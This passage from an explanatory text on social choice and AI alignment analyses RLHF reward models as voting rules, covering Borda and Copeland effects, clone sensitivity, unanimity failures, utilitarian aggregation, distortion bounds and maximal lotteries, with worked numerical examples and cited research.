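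A workplace chatbot with a single data policy shows how a natural constraint can fail. The staff choose between storing nothing (S), keeping conversations for a month (M), keeping them forever (F) and tracking users' locations (L). S is protected against the other three, and M is protected against F. Location tracking is a different sort of intrusion from keeping conversations, so L is not comparable with M or F. Gita ranks the options FLSM, with M last because she thinks a month is too short to be useful but long enough for a leak. Hugo ranks them MFLS.

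| Demand on the collective ranking | Reason |
|---|---|
| S above M | Gita objects to M |
| M above F | Hugo objects to F |
| F above L | Both prefer F |
| L above S | Both prefer L |

The demands form a cycle, so no acceptable rule exists. The protections contain no crown or diamond, but they are not a fork or a shattered fork either.

Removing the protection against location tracking would not help, because the same two rankings would still lead to the same requirements. A line of three protected options with a single unprotected one is therefore enough to create a conflict. Two separate protected pairs are also enough: the earlier rankings wxyz and yzwx conflict if x is protected against y and z against w. The rankings that the 2020 version gives for this case do not conflict.

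The company could repair its data policy in two ways. If it protects only the policy of storing nothing, the protections form a fork. Gita's objection still puts S above M, and the unanimous preferences put F above L and L above S. The collective ranking is FLSM, so the chatbot keeps conversations forever. Alternatively, the company could treat location tracking as worse than keeping conversations forever and put all four policies on one line of protection. The objections put S above M and M above F, and everyone prefers F to L. The ranking is SMFL, so the chatbot stores nothing, even though both members would prefer that it keep conversations forever.

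Neither result depends on how many people share Gita's or Hugo's view, because one objection is enough to keep a protected option on top. For the same reason, nobody can be a dictator as long as the group has at least two members and protects at least one option against another. Whoever decides which options to protect has most of the power, since with the same two rankings that decision determines whether the chatbot stores everything or nothing.

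## One reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons

The consent rules in the last section let one objection settle a question. Standard RLHF instead pools everybody's comparisons, usually without keeping track of who made them, and fits one set of scores to all of them. Under ideal conditions, we can work out which voting rule this is equivalent to.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF has three stages: collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them and training the chatbot on its scores. The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If answers x and y have the scores r(x) and r(y), the model predicts that the share of people who choose x is

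σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even split. If x leads by one point, 73% choose it, and if it leads by three points, 95% do.

Developers find the scores by minimising the *logistic loss*. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−g)) to the total, where g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A comparison adds 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by three points, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 3.05 if the chosen answer trails by three. The scores with the lowest total also make the observed choices most probable.

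In the third stage, training rewards the chatbot for a high average score but penalises drift away from the original model. In the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues, the trained chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. When β is large, a slight lead in score can make one answer far more likely than another. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.3. The higher-scoring one becomes 1.35 times as likely as the other if β is 1, but 20 times as likely if β is 10.

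### Why the scores follow Borda's method

An answer's *Borda score* is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The reward model ranks answers by this score in the ideal case, where there is one question, a fixed list of answers and unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs. In this case, the developers can also set each answer's reward without affecting any other answer's.

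Let P(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y. Raising x's score slightly lowers the loss for people who chose x over y and raises it for people who chose y over x. The net rate of change is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y), the predicted share for x minus the actual share. At the best fit, a small change in x's score cannot reduce the loss, so these differences must add up to zero over all the alternatives to x. The average predicted share for x therefore equals the average actual share, which is x's Borda score. The model may be wrong about every pair, as long as its errors for each alternative cancel out.

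Let f(t) be the average share that the model predicts for an answer with score t against an answer drawn from the whole list. We count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, which doesn't change the order of the Borda scores when all answers are equally common. f is the same for every answer and rises with t. Each answer's Borda score is f of its fitted score, so an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score.

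A best fit may not exist. If x and y are the only answers and everybody prefers x to y, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so the gap grows without limit. Adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores guarantees exactly one best fit. That fit still ranks the answers by Borda score, because the penalty only adds another term that rises with t.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind the proof appears in a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, and several others rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF. They describe it as a consequence of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is the identity of the person judging. Another is the instruction they received, since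 developers often merge data from people who judged helpfulness with data from people who judged harmlessness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range can indicate a disagreement that a single score would hide. When they trained it on merged data about helpfulness and harmlessness, its estimates revealed the conflict between the two, even without labels showing which set each comparison came from.

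### A worse copy that changes the winner

For the earlier question about stopping an antidepressant all at once, answer a explains the risks in full, and answer b tells the user to see a doctor. Of the people judging, 60% prefer a and 40% prefer b. With only these two answers, a gets the higher score.

Suppose we now add b′, which gives the same advice as b in slightly clumsier words. The 60% rank the answers a, b, b′, and the 40% rank them b, b′, a, so everyone's preference between a and b is unchanged.

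| Answer | Share against a | Share against b | Share against b′ | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Answer b now gets the highest score, although a is still the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by majority. The fitted scores imply that 42% of people prefer a to b and 78% prefer a to b′, when the true figure is 60% for both. The two errors cancel out, as the proof requires. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained chatbot gives b 95% of the time.

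This is the failure of independence from Arrow's theorem, but here the company controls the irrelevant option. If some answers appear in the comparisons more often than others, the Borda score gives them more weight. In this example, b overtakes a when b′ makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. The choice between a full explanation and a referral to a doctor can therefore depend on how often the model generated a clumsy sentence.

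The extra option does not have to be a copy. An example about colours in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has the same pattern of rankings as the earlier illustration of Borda's method. In that illustration, the winner beat the runner-up by 7 points to 6 but would have lost a direct vote between the two by three to two.

One argument for Borda's method is that, as Halpern and colleagues point out, it favours answers with broad support over ones that divide people, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. In the example with three answers, 40% of people rank a last and nobody ranks b last. But this argument for b depends on including b′, because without it 60% of people rank b last.

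The rule is vote-monotone, because moving the winner up in someone's ranking can raise only the winner's score. It is not Maskin monotone, as the same example shows. Suppose the 40% decide that b′ is worse than a, so their ranking becomes b, a, b′. No answer has overtaken b in anyone's ranking, but a's score rises to 0.8 and a wins. The rule is also not monotone along the scale, because the result depends on how many people hold each ranking even when the group is split between two opposite rankings.

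Borda's method can reward lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF can too. If the 40% truly rank the answers in the order b, a, b′, they can make b win by claiming to prefer b′ to a.

### Copies that nobody can tell apart

In the example, everyone notices that b′ is worse than b. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study copies that people like almost as much as the original. They call a training method robust if adding such a copy barely changes any of the scores, and they prove that standard RLHF is not robust.

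The proof uses three groups of people who choose with some randomness. On average, 64% prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. Adding up each answer's shares, with a half for the comparison with itself, gives 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c raises the total for b to 2.14 and the total for a only to 2.04, so b now wins because its 64% share against c counts twice.

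Developers can merge exact copies of an answer before training. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting the answers, and they prove that this method is robust to them. They place the answers in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each answer by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. Two near-copies split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. In the loss, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, and the fitted scores follow a weighted version of the Borda score.

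The proof assumes that people score two answers similarly whenever the answers are close in the space. It also assumes that people choose between answers at random, with odds that depend on the scores, so near-copies split the vote about evenly. The example with b′ breaks this assumption, because everyone prefers b to b′ every time. With a weight of one half on a and a quarter each on b and b′, b still wins by 0.575 to 0.55. Voting theorists would still count b and b′ as clones, because nobody ranks another answer between them. The weighted method therefore doesn't provide the independence of clones that Conitzer and colleagues recommend, and a small but obvious flaw in one copy, such as a spelling mistake, may be enough to make it fail.

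Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three kinds of judges, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art scored highest. With the weighted method, adding them barely changed the averages. The test used one question and simulated judges, and Procaccia and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. The weights also depend on which space someone chooses. Halpern and colleagues note that developers no longer need to find the duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close.

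### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Every share then becomes 0% or 100%, so an answer's Borda score is the proportion of its contests it wins. Ranking answers by this proportion is called the *Copeland rule*. In the example, a wins two contests, b wins one and b′ wins none, so a comes first.

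The rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%. Adding a near-copy of an answer can still change the result. In the cycle of Ana, Ben and Chloe, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie. If we add a copy of b that everyone ranks just below b, then a and b win two contests each, and c drops out of the tie.

A reward model can also follow the Copeland rule by accident. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF agrees with the majority, and picks the Condorcet winner, if only one person labels each comparison. A single label can't record a split, so each pair has an outright winner. However, the fitted scores then agree with the labels, which may differ from what most people think. If 60% of people prefer a to b, a judge drawn at random would still label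 b as better 40% of the time.

Developers could instead choose a voting rule openly and build it into the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that correspond to the Copeland rule and to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of people's pairwise preferences. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

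### When the model overrules everybody

A reward model with a separate score for each answer satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to a third answer also prefers x to that answer. So x does at least as well as y against every other answer and also beats y, which means its Borda score must be higher.

A real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't treat each one separately. In the simplest version, a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights, and changing one weight can change the scores of many answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a *linear* reward model can rank y above x even though everyone prefers x to y. This holds for the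 logistic loss and many similar losses.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a one-person example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In this version, with numbers filled in and thoroughness and tact as the features, the person gives tact a weight of 1 and thoroughness 0.1.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Tact | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
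| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The person ranks the answers a, c, b. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. The best fit then puts almost all the weight on thoroughness, because a differs from the other two answers by a whole point on that feature, and weighting it heavily lowers the loss on both comparisons that involve a. Answers b and c are almost the same, so ranking them wrongly adds only about 0.01 to the loss. The reward model therefore ranks b above c, even though it is fitted to only this person's comparisons and the person prefers c.

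Without the limit on the weights, the model could fit this person perfectly. But disagreement between several people has much the same effect as a limit. If some people prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large gap between the two scores fits one side's comparisons badly, so the best fit keeps the gap small. Ge and colleagues give an example with three answers, a near-copy of each, and two groups with opposite views about the three answers. Both groups prefer one of the copies to its original, but the fitted model scores the original higher.

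Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores given by a polynomial of any fixed degree, or by a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its weights. Two features and three people are enough for a counterexample, though the counterexamples grow from 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. If a model is flexible enough to give the answers in the data any combination of scores, the Borda theorem applies again and guarantees unanimity for those answers.

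These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur in real data. Unanimity is rare among thousands of judges. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. Halpern and colleagues note that the linear model is also a simplification, because developers often train the features along with the weights.

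### Repairs

Taking a majority vote on each pair first does not restore unanimity in a linear model. It does achieve what Ge and colleagues call *pairwise majority consistency*, which means that if the majority's preferences form a ranking and some choice of weights produces it, the model adopts that ranking. But they prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair violates unanimity in some cases, while the ordinary Copeland rule never does. The difference arises because a linear model can't produce every ranking. When no choice of weights produces the majority's ranking, the rule must choose another, and the majority verdicts don't show which preferences are unanimous.

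Ge and colleagues therefore design a rule that takes the unanimous preferences as an input. It considers only rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. From the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills each lower place in the same way. The rule respects unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, ranks an answer first if more than half of people do, and is vote-monotone. It also runs efficiently.

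The rule needs only the majority's preference on each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences, not anyone's full ranking. Developers could estimate these from a sample, although a sample may look unanimous when the whole population isn't. The guarantees also cover only the answers in the data, but a reward model is meant to score new ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. In the one-person example, the fit went wrong because two comparisons involved a large difference in thoroughness and the third a tiny one. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction and are all the same size. The guarantee extends to answers outside the data, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail. No real set of chatbot answers is this regular,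 but developers could get closer by choosing which pairs to show people or by giving some comparisons more weight.

### When the owner and the public take turns

Everything so far concerns a single round of training. In practice, people share some of a chatbot's answers online, and companies train later models partly on what was shared. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study what happens when this repeats indefinitely. In each round, the model's owner selects some of its outputs, with better ones more likely to be chosen, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The next model learns from that selection. The public then selects from the new model's outputs in the same way, and the outputs they select join the training data.

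The long-run outcome depends on which outputs each side likes best:

- If both sides have the same favourites, only those survive.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's survive, and among these the ones that the public likes most.

If the owner's only favourite is b and the public's is a, the chatbot ends up always giving b because the owner chooses first. Even if they share a single favourite, the chatbot eventually stops giving anything else.

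Falahati and colleagues conclude that whenever the two sides' favourites differ, the process cannot have all of these properties:

- *Full coverage*: outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a share of the total.
- *Symmetric influence*: swapping the two sides' preferences makes no difference to the outcome.
- *Independence from the starting point*: the outcome is the same whatever mixture of outputs the first model produced.

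Their own results on the long-run outcome limit the choice they present about which property to give up, because full coverage is impossible whenever the owner's and the public's favourites differ. If some favourites are shared, everything else disappears, and if none are, the public's favourites disappear. Accepting unequal influence or dependence on the starting point does not preserve full coverage, so an owner who wants to keep it would have to change the process itself.

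The theorem also assumes that there are only two parties with fixed preferences and that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly. Falahati and colleagues ran a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, in which the owner preferred shorter sentences than the public did. When their preferred lengths did not overlap, the average sentence length settled at around four words, close to what the owner wanted.

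## Adding up how much each person gains

Voting rules count how many people prefer one answer to another. An alternative is to assign each answer a *utility* for each person, a number that measures how much the answer is worth to them, and choose the answer with the highest average utility across people.

Majority voting and average utility can lead to different choices. Suppose 60% of people value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0.9, while the other 40% value a at 0 and b at 1. Answer a wins a vote by 60 to 40, but its average utility is 0.60, against 0.94 for b. Choosing b over a lowers utility by 0.1 for each person in the majority and raises it by 1 for each person in the minority.

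Apart from ties, this rule always gives an answer. It ranks x above y whenever everyone does, and raising someone's utility for the winner never makes that option lose. It avoids Arrow's theorem because the order of a and b depends on more than how people rank them. Adding a clumsy copy of b still doesn't affect that order, since both averages stay the same. However, the rule is not Maskin monotone. If the majority valued b at 0.2 instead of 0.9, b's average would fall to 0.52 and a would win, even though nobody's ranking had changed.

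### Harsanyi's theorem

Why use the average, and not the product of people's utilities or the utility of the worst-off person? The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential answer in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries, such as a chatbot that gives answer a with a probability of 30% and b otherwise. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
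- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two, and the group's must be too. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average, and only a weighted sum plus a constant fits this pattern for all odds.

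The product of people's utilities, unlike their sum, can be higher for a coin toss between two lotteries than for either lottery alone. If one lottery gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 3, both products are 3. A coin toss between the lotteries gives each person an expected utility of 2, so the product rises to 4.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason to consider only weighted sums. But the theorem's second assumption is debatable. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. A group that maximises expected utility and values both outcomes equally can't prefer the coin toss. Averages also don't reflect how equally people benefit. Halpern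 and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but many people would choose the first.

### Weights and units

Harsanyi's theorem can't establish that the weights are equal, because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change their preferences over lotteries, and the theorem still holds if their weight is a tenth as large. "Count everyone equally" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the units. In the opening example, dividing the minority's utilities by ten lowers *b*'s average to 0.58 and makes *a* the winner.

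One way to put people's gains on a common scale is to score everyone's worst answer 0 and their best 1. But this treats someone the worst answer would seriously harm the same as someone it would mildly annoy. The Bradley–Terry model instead measures how much people care by how consistently they choose, so a careful rater may appear to care more than they do. Sen also objected that the kind of utilities Harsanyi used describe how people choose between risks, which may not measure how well off they are.

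One advantage of averages over their rivals is that ranking answers by an average, or by any other weighted sum, requires only the gaps between each person's utilities. Comparisons can reveal only these gaps, because adding ten to all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices. The gaps aren't enough to identify who is worst off. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank the answers the same way for all utilities that fit the choices. They regard equal weights as the natural default, but call the choice of weights a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

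### What comparisons hide

If people always choose the answer they value more, the comparisons in the opening example show only that 60% prefer a. We would see the same data if 60% valued a at 1 and b at 0, and 40% valued a at 0.9 and b at 1. In that population, the average value is 0.96 for a and 0.40 for b.

Noise in people's choices helps show how strongly they prefer one answer to another, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is their utility and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Researchers often call it the temperature, although a higher value means less randomness. η describes the people judging, unlike β in the last section, which set how strongly training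 favours high scores.

When η is close to 0, people choose almost at random. When it is 4.6, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases, but chooses the better of two answers that differ by 0.1 only 61% of the time. In the opening example, b then wins 63% of the comparisons, because the majority's slight preference for a has little effect on their choices. When η is 46, people choose the better answer 99% of the time even when the gap is 0.1, and a wins again, with 59% of the comparisons.

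Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates alone can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility, even when there are only two answers, unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the gap in utility. If it did, every unit of utility would add the same amount to an answer's win rate, so the answer with the higher average would win. But the probability levels off as the gap grows, so strong preferences add less per unit than weak ones.

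For example, let η be 4.6, and suppose 19% of people prefer a by a whole unit while 81% prefer b by 0.1. The comparisons split almost evenly, but a brings an average gain of 0.19 and b only 0.08. If we swap a and b, the split is still almost even, but b is better. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, for any continuous response function and at least two types of people. One of their proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem.

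Reward-model training is biased against people with strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) studies linear utilities, in which each person attaches a weight to each feature of an answer. If the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, the reward model learns an average of people's weights that counts some people more than others. A person's influence depends on how steep the curve σ is at their typical preference, and the curve is steepest at zero, so people with strong preferences have less influence.

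Reward-model training follows the Borda score, which can favour an answer that nobody much likes. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one type of person values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. A second type has the reverse preferences, and a third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, even though their average value is 1 and that of both long and short summaries is 1.33.

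The Borda ranking also depends on how often each option appears in comparisons, as the clumsy copy example showed. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. By changing only these frequencies, they could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

### How much can be lost

The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. In the opening example, choosing option a gives a ratio of 0.94 to 0.60, or about 1.6. Without noise, the ratio has no limit. If 51% value a at 0.001 and b at 0, while 49% value a at 0 and b at 1, the majority chooses a, even though b's average utility is about 960 times as high.

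With noisy choices, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

however many people take part. For large η, this is about η/2.

In the proof, a population chooses among many possible answers. A small minority values one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at a tiny amount. Gölz and colleagues set the minority's size so that the population splits evenly on every pair of answers. The data then look the same whichever answer is special, so a method can only guess which one it is.

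The ratio comes from the shape of the curve. When η is 4.6, weak preferences shift the win rate by 1.15 per unit of utility, because the slope of σ at zero is a quarter. The minority's preference of one unit shifts it by only 0.49, from 50% to 99%. The two sides therefore balance when the minority's total gain from the special answer is about 2.3 times the majority's total gain from any other answer.

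For reward-model training with no penalty for drifting from the original model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable amount:

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

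The square arises because the Borda score compares answers indirectly, through their results against all the alternatives, and information about intensity is lost twice. For large η, Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of reward-model training is at least about η, twice the unavoidable amount. They point out that the same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

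### The cost of staying close to the original model

Gölz and colleagues prove that when training must also limit drift from the original model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. Here is a version of their example with η at 10:

| People | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as a or b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the one person in a thousand chooses b almost every time. The reward model therefore scores c highest, then b, then a.

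This would do no harm if the chatbot could give answer c. But suppose the original model almost never gives c and gives a and b equally often. The limit on drift lets training shift the chatbot between a and b but not to c, so it ends up giving b almost every time. The average utility of b is 0.001, about a hundredth of a's. If developers choose the pairs so that which answer appears depends on what it is paired with, the distortion can be unlimited for any η. A method that chooses answers by lottery keeps distortion to the unavoidable amount in all these cases.

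*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, a version of RLHF that caps the reward model's scores has distortion of at most a constant multiple of η, the best possible growth rate. The earlier result therefore mainly shows a risk of using old or borrowed data, rather than a flaw in RLHF itself. Developers can largely avoid the problem by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

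All these bounds describe the worst case, and distortion may be much lower with real preferences. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. When everyone received the same lottery over coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. It fell to 1.08 when the method could use each person's group memberships. They also prove that a method with this information can achieve the unavoidable bound for many overlapping groups at once.

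### Asking more of each person

Most of the difficulty comes from having only one answer from each person. If a population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each answer. Asking each person twice would distinguish these cases, because indifferent people would repeat their answer only half the time, while people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat theirs.

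Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. Developers could then maximise the average, the product or any other measure of welfare. Best-of-three questions work similarly under suitable conditions. When someone picks a from a, b and c, we learn that the same person prefers a to both b and c, which separate comparisons by different people can't show. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel, since people tend to decide faster when they care more, though reading speed presumably affects response times too.

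Collecting this information doesn't help unless the training method uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to reward-model training and to many standard voting rules. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, then use that estimate to make an approximate correction to the training.

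They also describe an exact method, which requires someone of every type to judge each pair. Suppose there are three types, and one prefers x to y by 3 units while the other two prefer y by 1 unit each. The total favours x by 1 unit, although most types prefer y. In the Bradley–Terry model with η at 1, the odds of choosing x are e^3 for the first type and e^(−1) for each of the others. The product of these odds is e, so all three are about 2.7 times as likely to agree on x as on y. Unanimous verdicts are therefore more often for the answer with the higher average.

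However, training then ignores every pair on which the types disagree, about nine-tenths of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such labels and reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who preferred different lengths of text, a reward model trained on ordinary anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of pairs in the same order as the average utility. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%.

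Developers can avoid wasting data by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. They then have to decide what to do with everyone's utilities.

### Measuring a chatbot by its effects on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues simplify that decision by describing a chatbot through its effects on people's welfare. They assume that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that the chatbot chooses between two replies to each question. For each question, they subtract the second reply's features from the first's and multiply the result by the chatbot's probability of choosing the first reply minus one half. The average over all questions is the chatbot's *impact*, a list with one number for each feature.

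Suppose users ask two equally common questions. The replies to the first differ by a unit of caution, and the replies to the second by a unit of directness. If the chatbot always gives the more cautious reply to the first and the more direct reply to the second, its impact is ¼ on each feature. Ines gains 4 from each unit of caution and 1 from each unit of directness. Jonas loses 2 from each unit of caution and gains 1 from each unit of directness. Compared with choosing replies at random, Ines gains 4 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 1.25, and Jonas gains −2 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = −0.25.

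The possible impacts here form a square, with corners at plus or minus ¼ on each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with finitely many questions, the possible impacts always form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Each person's welfare is a linear function of the impact, so some corner always has the highest average welfare. In the example, the best corner is the one just described, with an average gain of 0.5.

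Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF has the same impact as following a randomly chosen rater on each question, as long as the questions are the same in training and use. If Ines and Jonas are reliable raters, the chatbot gives the cautious reply half the time and the direct reply nearly always. Each of them gains 0.25, half the best average, because Ines's strong preference for caution counts no more than Jonas's weaker preference against it.

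A developer can add limits on harm, because a requirement such as "nobody does worse than under random choice" only cuts off part of the polytope. In the example, the best remaining chatbot gives the cautious reply 75% of the time. Jonas then neither gains nor loses, Ines gains 0.75 and the average falls to 0.375. The limit has the same effect as counting Jonas's utility twice as much as Ines's. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the approach to the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers, both RLHF and maximizing the average left some people worse off than random choice. A limit on harm prevented this but lowered the average, and the loss fell on a small number of people.

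To use the method, a developer must know in advance which features make everyone's utility linear, how much each person cares about each feature, how much weight each person gets, and which questions users will ask. The weights raise the same problem as in Harsanyi's theorem, and data about preferences cannot settle it.

As with the scores discussed earlier, people can gain by exaggerating. If Jonas claims to lose 10 from each unit of caution, the less cautious reply now has the highest average, and his true gain rises from −0.25 to 0.75. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider misreporting a minor issue for today's chatbots but expect it to matter more as AI systems make weightier decisions. One of their remedies is to let people vote on each question separately, which gives nobody a reason to lie. But a vote records only which reply a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it, and capturing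 that strength was the reason for using utilities.

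## Choosing an answer by lottery

When Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings form a cycle, no rule that treats all people and all options alike can pick a single winner. A lottery can treat them all alike by giving each level of caution a probability of one third. *Maximal lotteries* extend this idea to every possible set of rankings. They suit chatbots in one respect, because a language model already chooses its words partly at random.

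### A lottery that nothing beats

The *majority margin* of x over y is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. To compare two lotteries, we draw an option from each and average the margin over the possible draws. A lottery is *maximal* if its average margin over every other lottery is at least zero. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) explains that if we pick a member of the group at random and draw an option from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, the member is at least as likely to prefer the maximal lottery's option as to prefer the other one.

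Suppose ten people choose between answering in full (a), giving general information (b) and declining (c). Three have the ranking abc, three bca, three cab and one bac. Then 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a, so the margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The maximal lottery gives a with a probability of 50%, and b and c with 25% each. It ties with every option:

| Rival | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of c | Average margin |
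|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| b | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| c | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option a has the highest probability because b's victory over c is the largest. An option can therefore be more likely to win than one that more people rank first. Here a is twice as likely as b to be chosen, although four of the ten people rank b first and only three rank a first.

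### Why there is always an answer

Suppose two players each choose an option without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of their option over the second player's, and the second player loses whatever the first gains. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if there are finitely many options, the first player can guarantee a certain average payoff by choosing at random with the right probabilities, and the second player can prevent them from averaging more. The players could swap places without changing the game, so this payoff must be zero, and a lottery that guarantees zero is maximal.

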